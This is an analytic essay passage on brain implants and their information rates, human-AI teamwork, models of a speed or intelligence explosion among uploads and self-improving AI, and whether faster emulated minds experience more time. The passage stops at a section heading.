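Researchers have so far tested brain implants mainly on people who have lost the use of their hands or voice. The implants record from a part of the brain that controls movement while the user tries to write or speak. Software matches this activity to letters or speech sounds, then uses a language model to find the most likely sentence, based on which words tend to follow one another.

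Willett and colleagues tested the approach on a man with paralysed hands in *High-performance brain-to-text communication via handwriting* (2021). He imagined writing each letter with a pen and produced 90 characters, or about 18 words, a minute. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), they decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. A man with ALS in Card and colleagues' *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024) used his implant for more than 248 hours of conversation at home and elsewhere.

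The table compares these results with ordinary typing and speech. It counts each character as one bit, as Zheng and Meister do, and ignores errors.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant, imagined handwriting, 2021 | 18 | 1.5 | About 6% of characters |
| Implant, attempted speech, 2023 | 62 | 5 | 24% of words |
| Implant, attempted speech, 2024 | 32 | 3 | 2.5% of words |
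| Average typing | 51 | 4 | — |
| Fast typing | 120 | 10 | — |
| Recommended narration | 160 | 13 | — |

Both speech decoders chose from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. When limited to 50 words, the 2023 system got about 9 per cent of words wrong. Willett's team also showed that an automatic correction program could have cut the handwriting error rate to below 1 per cent.

For someone who can barely speak, 32 accurate words a minute is a large improvement. But every one of these implants is slower than a healthy person's speech. Each result also comes from a single participant, so the table cannot show how much of the difference between two systems is due to the hardware and how much to the user.

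These decoders are an imperfect test of Musk's argument because they decode attempts to move. A woman who tries to pronounce a word presumably takes about as long as she would to say it aloud. To be faster than the body, an interface would have to detect a thought before it becomes an attempt to move.

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz and colleagues (2025) asked people with brain implants to imagine saying sentences without trying to speak. A decoder turned their brain activity into words with up to 74 per cent accuracy, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words. It could also pick up some of the numbers that participants said silently to themselves while counting shapes on a screen. To protect privacy, the team tested a system that started decoding only when the user thought of a particular phrase, which it recognised more than 98 per cent of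 the time.

The silent counting illustrates Jiang's main point about output. An implant with more electrodes will detect more of the words in a user's brain, including words she is only reading, considering, suppressing or remembering. She still has to select and confirm the ones she wants to say, and more electrodes do not make that faster. If an implant offered her ten candidate sentences a second, her output would depend on how fast she could check them. Prediction can reduce the checking, as when a phone finishes a familiar phrase, but it helps least when she has something new to say.

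Devices that stay outside the skull are slower still. A P300 speller shows a grid of 36 characters and flashes them in groups. About 300 milliseconds after the user's chosen character flashes, her brain produces a characteristic response that scalp sensors can detect. One choice from 36 carries about 5.2 bits. According to *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models*, a 2026 analysis, each choice takes at least 1.5 seconds, which limits the speller to about 3.4 bits a second. A more realistic minimum of three seconds halves that, and a better language model would not raise either limit.

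Another 2026 study, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, tested a headband that lets users move a pointer without their hands. Users managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second with the headband and 4.8 to 6.4 with a mouse.

### Writing signals into the brain

Sending signals into the brain can make a person faster, at least when they lack information they would normally have. In *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control*, Flesher and colleagues (2021) gave a paralysed man control of a robotic arm. When they also stimulated the part of his brain that registers touch, so he could feel the robot's hand make contact, his typical time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. The stimulation carried very little information, but it let him feel at the right moment that he had a grip.

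Restoring sight has been harder. Zheng and Meister call electrode implants in the eye altogether unsuccessful, because after decades of work all the patients remained legally blind. They suggest having a computer describe the scene aloud instead. Newer results are better. Holz and colleagues (2025), in *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision*, fitted tiny light-powered chips to people who had lost their central vision to a disease of the retina. Of the 32 who completed a year, 26 could see meaningfully better on an eye chart. They had regained some of their ordinary sight, but still had to read the letters in the usual way.

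Nobody has written knowledge or a skill into a human brain. Bostrom argued that this is likely to be difficult because brains, unlike computers, don't store data in standard formats that would let them exchange files. Each brain develops its own way of representing what it knows, so a pattern of activity that means "piano" in one person's brain might mean nothing in another's.

Jiang adds that a skill such as playing the piano is not wholly in the brain. A pianist learns movements that suit the length of her fingers and the strength of her muscles, and she learns to correct her own errors. Someone with different hands who received her brain's patterns would still have to practise. Brain stimulation might make that practice more effective by helping the right synapses change, so learning could become faster but not instant. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge would be easier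 to transfer.

### Neuralink and Merge Labs

Neuralink's strongest early result came from its first user, Noland Arbaugh, who lost the use of his arms and legs in a diving accident. In 2024 the company reported that he could select squares on a grid with a computer cursor at 8 bits a second, while people using an ordinary mouse could reach about 10 on the same test. Musk told Fridman that only about 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes were working at the time.

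The test uses a standard formula:

bits a second = log₂(number of squares − 1) × (correct − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

On a grid of 900 squares, 8 bits a second means about 49 correct selections a minute with no mistakes. That is impressive cursor control, but it does not necessarily measure thought, because the computer shows the user which square to choose and he only has to aim. The company itself reported the result, in which one man came close to what other people do with a mouse.

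In August 2024, Fortune quoted Musk as saying that within "the next year or two" someone with an implant would be able to beat a professional video-game player because of a faster reaction time. That claim is more plausible than the one about a million bits a second, because a fast reaction doesn't need to carry much information. A simple reaction takes about a fifth of a second, and bypassing the nerves and muscles of the arm might save a few hundredths of a second. Most of the remaining time is spent seeing the target and starting the response, which would still happen in the brain.

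Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Neuralink would focus for its first several years on repairing neurological damage, including with a device to stimulate the visual cortex of blind people. He also wants paralysed users to communicate faster than healthy people, and his long-term aim is closer cooperation between people and AI. By January 2026 Neuralink's trials had 21 participants. The implants had let paralysed people use computers again, but the trials had not tested whether implants could take people beyond normal human abilities.

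Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, announced about $250 million of funding the same month. It plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive signals with methods such as ultrasound, which reaches deep into the brain without wires in the tissue. The company presented no results from human trials at its launch. Existing ultrasound recordings mostly track changes in blood flow, which lag neural activity by a second or more. Merge Labs would need a much faster signal to match the speed of speech, let alone exceed it.

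### People working with AI

The loosest form of merging, working with AI through an ordinary screen, has the best evidence because millions of people already do it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

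When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI usually improved on what they could do alone. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse, apparently because people often could not tell when to trust the AI. Combining the two also tended to hurt performance on decisions, such as judging whether a review was fake, and worked relatively better for creating things. Most of these experiments measured the quality of the work, not its speed, and they used AI systems that are now old. But as AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, and the combinations did worst where the AI was already better.

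Experiments on whether AI speeds up work have given mixed results. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and allowed them to use AI on a random half. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Part of the extra time went on writing requests, waiting for answers and checking them. METR reported in February 2026 that newer data suggested AI made programmers faster, but it considered the data unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

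Data on programmers' output show far larger gains. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what could produce such a gap. If coding originally took about 36 per cent of the time, and AI made it 2.8 times faster while everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by 30 per cent. Even instantaneous coding would raise them by only about 56 per cent. This estimate is rough, because more activity does not always mean faster work and a release may now contain more than it used to. But if it is close, a neural interface would add little for these programmers. It would save them some typing, much of which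 AI already does for them, but they would still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

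## Whether faster minds would shorten the time between generations

An upload that designs computers might come to think faster through its work, unlike human programmers, who do not think faster as a result of finishing their work sooner. Once each new machine was ready, the upload could move to it and design the next one in less time. The generation interval is the clock time between one generation of minds and the more capable generation that it designs. Several writers have argued that each interval would be shorter than the last, and that the shortening could continue unchecked.

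### Raising, copying and designing minds

People take about 25 years to raise a child to adulthood. If a computer simulated the parents, the child and their home at 1,000 times normal speed, the upbringing would take about nine days, but the child would probably be no more capable than its parents.

Copying an adult skips the upbringing. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) noted that training the first intelligent machine would be expensive, but training the next would cost very little because its memory could be transferred. If an upload's synapses filled 800 trillion bytes, a link that carried a trillion bytes a second would copy them in about 13 minutes. The copy of an engineer would have all her training and be exactly as skilled.

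In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) calls a method of creating minds "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent minds. Sexual reproduction is not obviously extendible, and he doubts that brain emulation is either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate emulation only matches the same brain more closely. Uploads would therefore need another method to exceed human intelligence, though Chalmers thinks that fast uploads, or large groups of them, might find one much sooner than we could. Until they did, each new generation of uploads would improve only in speed.

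### The speed explosion

Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, set out the feedback in terms of the number of researchers rather than their speed. He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years, and that the rate depends on how many computer scientists are at work. Once AI had added as much research capacity as the human scientists provided, the next doubling would take two years. He wrote this as two equations:

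dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial together, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the amount spent each year on artificial researchers, and A is 0.173, which makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. In the first equation, a given budget buys more artificial researchers as computing gets cheaper, and in the second, more researchers make the price of computing fall faster.

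Together, the equations imply that c becomes infinite in a finite time. If each year's budget could buy a tenth of the original community at the starting price, this takes about 11 years. With a budget ten times larger, it takes about four and a half years, and with one ten times smaller, about 21.

Most of the growth comes at the end. With the middle budget, the community takes more than five years to double and nearly ten to grow tenfold. It reaches a hundred times its original size about six weeks before the infinite point. Solomonoff did not expect anything infinite to happen, writing that infinities usually show that equations have stopped being valid. He also wrote that the falling price of computing had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and admitted that believing in further, undiscovered ones was a matter of faith.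 He still thought a hundredfold expansion was very likely within those 11 years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his writing on the dangers of AI, replaced the number of researchers with their speed in a 1996 web essay. As Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes it, the argument starts from computing speed that doubles every two years, changes this to two years "of work", and then to two "subjective years of work". The changes are easy to miss, and the conclusion depends on four premises:

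- Computing speed doubles every two years and will go on doubling.
- Researchers' work causes the doublings, so two years' worth of work produces one, however quickly the researchers get through it.
- Minds running on computers take over the research, and they think twice as fast on a computer that is twice as fast.
- Nothing but thinking takes up any time.

If all four hold, the first doubling takes two clock years, the second takes one and the third takes six months:

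2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The sum never exceeds four, so an endless series of doublings would be over within four years. Chalmers gives the same argument and adds a version in which each new machine is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, so that speed and intelligence would both pass any finite level within the four years. He considers it logically possible for either explosion, in speed or in intelligence, to happen without the other.

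The designers would notice no acceleration, because every doubling would take them two subjective years. Hutter points out that if their simulated surroundings sped up with them, they would see a change only in the outside world, which would seem to slow down and eventually stop.

Yudkowsky soon played the argument down. He told Hanson, in the discussion with Finney and colleagues, that it was an introduction to positive feedback and did not describe a plausible situation, partly because nothing justified an endless series of doublings. But he also called it pessimistic because it left out any improvement in the quality of thought.

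The first premise also looks weaker now, because processor speeds have long been nearly flat. Vinge suggested in 1993 that hardware might begin to level off in the early 2000s if nobody could automate chip design, but the main obstacle turned out to be heat. Manufacturers have kept fitting more transistors on each chip, which makes it easier to run more minds but speeds up a single mind only to a limited extent.

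### Waiting for the new machine

The fourth premise is the easiest to correct. Somebody has to manufacture each new computer and check that it works, and fast thinking does not shorten that step. Suppose it takes a fixed time w. If n counts the doublings already completed, starting from 0, the next interval is:

interval = 2/2ⁿ + w years

The table uses a w of three months.

| Doubling | Designers' speed, s | Time spent designing | Total time with no wait | Total time with a three-month wait |
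|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2.25 years |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 3.5 years |
| 3rd | 4 | 6 months | 3.5 years | 4.25 years |
| 5th | 16 | 6 to 7 weeks | 3.9 years | 5.1 years |
| 10th | 512 | 34 hours | Just under 4 years | 6.5 years |
| 20th | 524,288 | 2 minutes | Just under 4 years | 9 years |

By the tenth doubling, nearly all the time between doublings is spent waiting. From then on, speed doubles about every three months, which is about a sixteenfold increase each year. This growth is exponential, so speed never becomes infinite in a finite time. The long-run pace depends only on the waiting time, w, so designers who thought ten times faster would reach that pace sooner, but their speed would then grow at the same rate.

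The choice of w therefore matters more than anything about the minds. Three months is roughly how long a factory takes to process an advanced chip once the design is final, but building the factory takes several years. If every doubling had to wait three years for a new factory, ten doublings would take 34 years, compared with 20 at the old rate of one every two years. Chip companies avoid this delay by starting work on a factory long before they finish designing the chips it will make.

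Fast designers could overlap their work too. At s = 512, a three-month wait lasts 128 subjective years. If they used that time to plan a machine four times faster instead of twice as fast, speed would grow 256-fold a year instead of sixteenfold. How far ahead they could design would depend on how much they could learn without building anything. By Yudkowsky's rule, 128 years of thought should produce 64 doublings, but it is hard to believe that anyone could design a computer 18 billion billion times faster than any existing one without testing any parts.

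Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion* also suggests that computing speed is not what holds up chip design. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers much slower or much faster desktop computers would lengthen or shorten an 18-month doubling time by about a month. Speeding up the engineers themselves might make more difference than speeding up their tools, but they would still need results from the factory.

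### Whether the wait could shrink

A limit point would return if w itself fell quickly enough. If the first wait were three months and each later one were 10 per cent shorter, the waits would total two and a half years, and the series would end after six and a half years. A slower decline, in which the tenth wait was a tenth as long as the first and the hundredth a hundredth as long, would not be enough, because the total would still grow without limit.

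Hutter accepts that factory machines would have to make the new computers, but he expects the fast minds to design better factory machines too, at an accelerating pace. Better machines should shorten part of the wait. Robots can move parts more quickly, and small robots can move faster than large ones. Other steps depend on how fast a chemical reacts or a layer of material grows, and speeding those up too much produces faulty chips. Testing a part for slow wear also takes time, although engineers already shorten such tests by running parts hot.

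The wait between generations might therefore fall a long way and then level off. If it levelled off at one week, speed would double 52 times a year. This is still ordinary exponential growth, but in practice it would differ little from Yudkowsky's series because the designers would soon reach physical limits.

### Physical ceilings

Only about twenty doublings raise s from 1 to 1,000,000. They take four years with no wait, nine years with a three-month wait for each doubling and 24 years with a one-year wait. The infinite part of the series makes little difference, because few further doublings may be possible. At s = 1,000,000, light travels only 3 centimetres in one of an emulation's time steps.

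Chalmers concedes that relativity and quantum mechanics rule out an infinite explosion. He thinks the argument survives because human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so speed and intelligence might still rise far beyond human levels in a short time. That reply is fair, but it changes the claim from infinite growth to finite growth, whose size and speed depend on how high the limits are and how long the waits are.

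Hutter distinguishes two ways of adding computing power. An inward explosion turns a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers, and stops when the matter has become "computronium", the best computer that physics allows. An outward explosion turns more and more matter into computers of the same kind. Only the inward explosion makes individual minds faster, while the outward one makes room for more minds. Outward growth cannot stay exponential indefinitely either. Nothing can spread faster than light, so the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

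### Whether ideas get harder to find

Yudkowsky's second premise also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. In the discussion with Finney and colleagues, Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened to match. As far as he knew, it had not shortened in proportion to the number of hardware researchers either, and he asked whether anyone had figures.

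*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Since the doubling time hardly changed, each doubling must have needed about 14 per cent more research than the one before.

Growth economists describe this with an equation for the production of ideas. A simple version, with a term for the researchers' speed, is:

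growth rate of technology = θ × (s × N) ÷ A^β

A is the level of technology, N is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. In a speed explosion, the researchers' speed, s, rises in proportion to A because better computers run them faster. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(1 − β), so it rises as technology advances if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1.

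| β | Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Clock intervals in years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | 2, 1, 0.5 … | Limit point after 4 years |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times as much | 2, 1.15, 0.66 … | Limit point after 4.7 years |
| 1 | Twice as much | 2, 2, 2 … | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 | Eight times as much | 2, 8, 32 … | Growth slows down |

The figures for transistors imply a β of about 0.2. Rising difficulty at that rate would delay the limit point by only about eight months, because each doubling takes a little more work but makes the designers twice as fast. Hanson's objection therefore weakens the case for a speed explosion less than it seems to. The wait for new machines, which the equation omits, is a much bigger obstacle.

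Having 18 times as many researchers may have failed to speed up progress because the extra people mostly got in one another's way or repeated one another's work, and not because ideas became harder to find. The figures are consistent with both explanations. If crowding was the cause, making researchers faster should help more than adding researchers, because one fast researcher does not duplicate her own work.

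Solomonoff thought that combining minds would do even better. In an afterthought to his essay, he suggested that a machine with n times the processing power would produce much more than n times as much science, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, while human colleagues have to put theirs into words. He gave no evidence for this, and the tests in which extra processors slowed down a brain model suggest that sharing can also slow a machine down.

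Bloom and his colleagues found that research had become much less productive in the American economy as a whole. Research effort had to double every 13 years just to keep growth steady, and they put β at about 3. At that β, speed-ups that only kept pace with general technology would not produce a runaway. But computers have improved far faster than technology in general. If the researchers' speed doubled every three months, then under the equation general technology would eventually double every nine months, far faster than anything in history. This again assumes that research consists entirely of thought. Bloom's team measured research effort by spending, much of which pays for laboratories and trials that fast minds could not speed up.

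The equation is easier to justify for speed than for intelligence, because speed has a natural unit. Chess programs' Elo ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, although their computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy cites this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so the same line also shows exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers acknowledges that an argument for an explosion that works on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on another.

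He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. If a 10 per cent gain in intelligence led to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, 2.5 per cent in the one after, and so on, intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above where it started. He doubts this would happen, arguing that small differences in ability between people can lead to large differences in what they design. He also argues that even a limited gain in intelligence would have some of the effects of an explosion if it came with a large gain in speed.

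### Hanson's economy of copies

Extra transistors that cannot make one mind much faster can still run more minds. Hanson's account of rapid growth relies mainly on this increase in the number of minds and requires neither a speed explosion nor any improvement in intelligence.

In today's economy, machines can multiply faster than the people who use them. A firm that buys a second computer for each of its engineers gets less from it than from the first, so returns to investment fall. If the firm could buy an engineer along with each computer, they need not fall. The workforce would then grow as fast as the owners could pay for hardware. Growth follows a simple rule:

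growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of equipment

Suppose a million dollars' worth of computers, uploads and factories produced ten million dollars of output a year, after repairs, and their owners reinvested 80 per cent of it. The economy would grow at a continuously compounded rate of 800 per cent a year, doubling about every 32 days. Real economies produce far less than a dollar of output a year for each dollar of equipment and buildings. Hanson's scenario depends on computers cheap enough to repay their cost in weeks by doing a skilled person's work.

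The rule does not include the researchers' speed, because running a mind for a subjective hour costs roughly the same at any moderate speed. Fast minds would help mainly by shortening the delays in planning and managing new factories.

Hanson supports his estimate with economic history, as Hutter reports. The world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming spread, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Farming made growth about 280 times faster, and the Industrial Revolution made it another 60 times faster. Speedups of the same size would cut a 15-year doubling time to about 20 days or three months, respectively. Hutter quotes Hanson as expecting a virtual economy to double monthly or even weekly, and Hanson settled on roughly a month in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*.

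Two past accelerations are not much to extrapolate from. Hutter cites the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's warning that the choice of data can produce almost any dramatic growth curve. The warning concerned Kurzweil's graphs, but prehistoric growth rates are at least as uncertain, and dividing history differently might reveal more accelerations or none.

Yudkowsky criticised Hanson from the other direction in a mock-biblical parody for the same discussion. In it, Hanson the economist sees the singularity proceeding "at a rapid but knowable pace, like all other revolutions". Yudkowsky thought past revolutions were no guide, because technology that could improve minds would break the pattern. His criticism applies to the extrapolation from history but not to the rule about reinvestment, which would hold for uploads of ordinary ability.

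Raw materials and energy are a more practical difficulty. Civilisation uses about 20 terawatts of power, and sunlight reaches the Earth at about 170,000 terawatts. An economy that started at today's energy use and doubled every month would need more than all that sunlight after 13 months, unless it became much more energy-efficient. Monthly doubling could still transform the world before it stopped, since 13 doublings would multiply output by about 8,000.

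Economists have begun to analyse AI in the same way. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes an economy in which AI can do 20 per cent of the tasks in every sector. The AI raises output directly and helps with research, and some of the extra output pays for computers to run more AI. The article concludes that an intelligence explosion "has become a question of parameters". For uploads, the parameters would include the price of hardware, how quickly research gets harder and how much of the work still depends on people or machines outside the computer.

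### What AI research has measured so far

Nobody can measure these feedbacks in uploads, but researchers have been trying for decades to make programs improve themselves. Solomonoff described two early attempts. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could not get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did well in several other areas but failed to devise good rules of thumb for its own use.

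Today's AI plays a large part in building its successors. The process in which AI helps to make better AI is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic says that its model Claude now writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from under 5 per cent before the preview release of its programming tool, Claude Code. Code output per person has risen eightfold. In May 2026, Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* reported that design cycles were getting shorter, though people were still involved in them.

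These are a company's figures about its own product, and they measure the amount of code produced rather than progress. Suppose coding used to take a third of the time needed to develop a new model, and an eightfold rise in output means coding now takes an eighth as long. By Amdahl's law, development would be about 1.4 times faster, and a one-year generation interval would fall to eight and a half months. Even instantaneous coding would shorten it only to eight months. The next model would have to speed up the rest of the work to reduce the interval further, such as choosing experiments and running them on a limited supply of chips.

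A runaway requires more than one shortening of the interval. In terms of the idea equation, each improvement in AI has to raise the speed of research by more than the next improvement raises its difficulty. The coding figures roughly indicate the gain in speed but don't measure the rise in difficulty. AI companies have also been buying far more computing power, so they would probably have produced better models sooner even without AI's help.

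Damien Sullivan, a participant in the Finney discussion, had pointed out in 1998 that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and probably could not have done so without them. He could see why this would keep progress exponential, but not why it would make progress "explosive".

Economists are now trying to work out what would shorten the time between generations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, models several ways in which AI might speed up AI research. Two of the nine write on METR's website (2026) that AI's capabilities have grown rapidly for five years and that they want to know whether to expect an acceleration. They also complain that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. Semafor, for example, suggests it may already be happening because AI has helped to design AI for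 years. By that standard, Sullivan's chip engineers were doing it too. A stricter definition would require the feedback to keep accelerating progress without larger budgets, and neither Anthropic's coding figures nor Semafor's report is evidence of that.

Evidence from AI would apply only partly to uploads. AI developers can change a model's design, training data and size, so their method is extendible in Chalmers's sense. They can also produce a better model on the chips they already have. Uploads would usually need new hardware to become faster, so each generation would have to wait for factories to make it.

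Uploads might improve as quickly as software during one stage, while their designers were removing unneeded biological detail. The first emulation would probably include more detail than it needed, because nobody would yet know what was safe to leave out. If it needed 10¹⁸ operations for each second of brain time, and its designers found that 10¹⁵ were enough, they could run it up to a thousand times faster on the same computer, a gain of about ten doublings. Between versions, they would have to check that the simplified mind still learned and remembered normally, which would take less time as the upload sped up. A test lasting one subjective month would take a month of clock time at s = 1 and 43 minutes at s = 1,000. The intervals between those doublings could therefore shrink much as Yudkowsky described. Once there was no more detail to remove, further speedups would again have to wait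 for faster chips.

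## Whether a faster mind experiences more

An upload running at s = 1,000 gets through a thousand hours of processing in each clock hour. That is true by definition, and it leaves open what the upload experiences, if it experiences anything. Suppose it has a headache that lasts one clock hour. Anyone deciding how urgently to treat the headache would need to know three things:

- whether a speeded-up emulation is conscious at all;
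- whether the hour feels longer to the upload than an hour feels to a person;
- whether that makes the headache worse.

An upload might be conscious without an hour feeling any longer to it than to us. Even if the hour felt like six weeks, the upload might feel only an hour's worth of pain.

### Whether a speeded-up emulation would be conscious

Functionalists think a good enough emulation would be conscious, because its states would interact as the brain's did. Their best-known argument comes from Chalmers. As Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* retells it, scientists replace a patient's neurons one at a time with silicon neurons that behave exactly like living ones, so her behaviour never changes. If the finished silicon brain were not conscious, her consciousness must have vanished when one particular neuron was replaced, or faded while she kept insisting that her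 headache hurt as much as ever. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that she would still be conscious.

His patient stays at normal speed, but the argument extends to faster minds. Suppose engineers simulate her surroundings too and raise s by 1 per cent at a time. After about 700 steps she is running at s = 1,000, and no step has changed anything she sees or says. If she is no longer conscious, then, as before, her consciousness must have either vanished at one step or faded without her noticing.

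In both versions, the engineers choose each change to keep her behaviour the same, so she would report a headache whether or not she still felt one. The argument makes it seem strange that she could lose consciousness without any outward sign, but it does not rule this out.

Supporters of integrated information theory, including the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who developed it, expect an ordinary computer to have almost no consciousness, even if it runs an emulation that behaves exactly like the original person. They hold that a physical system is conscious to the extent that its parts, working together, constrain one another's past and future states more than they would separately, a quantity they call phi. A brain's neurons act on one another directly, through a vast number of loops. Supporters of the theory expect phi to be much lower in a computer because the emulated neurons are numbers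 in memory, and the physical parts are transistors that each affect only a few others at a time.

Hardware with a physical circuit for each neuron might do better by this measure, which would make the analogue chip BrainScaleS-2 a more promising design for a fast conscious mind than a supercomputer. Critics object that the theory implies some very simple grids of components are conscious, and nobody can calculate phi for anything as large as a brain.

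The neuroscientist Anil Seth instead defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness probably depends on being alive. Brains evolved to keep bodies alive, and Seth argues that emotion and the sense of self arise from how the brain constantly predicts and regulates the body's condition. Neurons also have to keep themselves alive, and he doubts that anyone can separate this from the signals they send. If he is right, nobody could make the perfect silicon neuron that Chalmers's argument requires. Programmers could add a simulated metabolism to an emulation, but it would not keep anything alive.

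No experiment can yet settle this disagreement. Researchers identify consciousness in people mainly by asking them, and under all three views an emulation would give the same answers as the original person.

### Whether consciousness could depend on clock time

Someone could accept that an emulation is conscious at s = 1 and still doubt that it is conscious at s = 1,000, because consciousness may require certain events to happen at a particular rate in physical time.

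Seth thinks the role of time in computation is a reason to doubt that computers could be conscious at any speed. An algorithm fixes only the order of its steps. A microsecond or a million years could pass between two of them, and it would still be the same algorithm. A living brain can't pause like this, because its chemicals keep spreading and its cells keep using energy. Experience also seems to flow continuously, so Seth doubts that a process with no timing of its own could produce it.

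Some neuroscientists have proposed that consciousness depends on groups of neurons firing together about 40 times a second. At s = 1,000, the emulated neurons would do so 40,000 times a second. If the rhythm matters because it lets neurons act together, speeding it up should do no harm, since every other interval in the brain shrinks by the same factor. The absolute rate would matter only if the rhythm had to affect something that did not speed up with it. Even at s = 1, the rhythm in a digital emulation is a pattern of changing numbers, and nothing in the computer has to vibrate 40 times a second.

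*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a bioethics thesis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether some crucial process might run at a fixed speed. Suppose engineers slowed an upload down but its experience continued at the old pace. The upload would answer a friend's question at the right point in the conversation, but would have experienced the question before the friend asked it. The thesis calls such a mind "jet lagged" and treats the result as absurd. It adds that physical limits such as the speed of light might stop a mind from running too fast, but would not stop it from running slowly.

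This is a good argument against the idea that experience keeps its own pace while the rest of the mind changes speed. It is weaker against the idea that experience stops outside a certain range of speeds, because there would then be no experience to arrive early or late. But nobody has identified a process that would limit experience to such a range.

### How long an hour would feel

An upload would not notice its own speed if its simulated surroundings kept pace with it. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen makes the same point about hummingbirds in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025). Time seems to pass neither quickly nor slowly to a mind running at its normal speed, whatever that speed is, so there would be little point in asking an upload whether time seemed to pass slowly.

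Mogensen also separates how long people believe an experience lasted from how long it felt. If someone is in pain for six minutes but believes it was five, she has still had six minutes of pain. The two can differ in practice. In the 2023 version of his paper, he reports that people with depression tend to feel that time passes slowly, yet estimate durations about as well as anyone else.

A stimulant may make a person's thoughts race and convince her that more time has passed than really has. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish both of these effects from a change in subjective time. Her neurons are probably still computing at about the usual speed, but her brain switches between thoughts more often and spends less time on each. An upload on a faster computer would do all its processing faster.

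To compare felt duration across minds, Mogensen looks for what changes in a person when time feels unusually slow, then asks whether its normal level differs between kinds of mind. He considers two candidates.

The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips use the speed of thought to explain why time seems to slow down in an accident. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took only a few seconds. On their account, his thoughts sped up while the events around him did not, and he was aware of the difference. An upload that thought 1,000 times as fast as a human (s = 1,000) and watched the real world through a camera would experience the same effect much more strongly. In simulated surroundings sped up to match, each hour would feel normal, but the upload would live through a thousand of them in one hour of clock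 time.

The other candidate is the number of perceptual frames. The biologist Karl Ernst von Baer suggested in the nineteenth century that experience consists of separate moments, like the frames of a film, and that we measure time by how quickly they follow one another. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme defends a modern version, in which each frame counts as one unit of felt duration.

Some evidence suggests that people see in frames. Spinning wheels can appear to turn backwards even in steady light, as they do on film. In an experiment by Herzog and colleagues, people watched a stream of lines in which small sideways shifts appeared at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. The first two shifts cancelled each other out, but the third stayed visible, even though it followed the second after a much shorter gap. One would expect this if the brain processes visual input in separate windows of about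 450 milliseconds. However, Mogensen mentions a review that found the evidence for frames unconvincing. Even if people do see in frames, what they see might change in jumps while they remain conscious throughout.

With windows of 450 milliseconds, a person would have 8,000 frames in an hour. An upload at s = 1,000 would have eight million frames in a clock hour, and a thousand times as many thoughts as the person. The two accounts therefore agree if everything in the brain speeds up together, but disagree if only thoughts or only frames speed up.

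*The Subject in Subjective Time* rejects the frame account with the case of someone who has more frames each second but thinks no faster. She would take as long as before to follow a conversation. She would see it in finer detail, like a film with more pictures per second, but it would not last longer for her. If more frames did make the conversation feel longer, she would experience its end before it happened.

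### Evidence from falls and flickering lights

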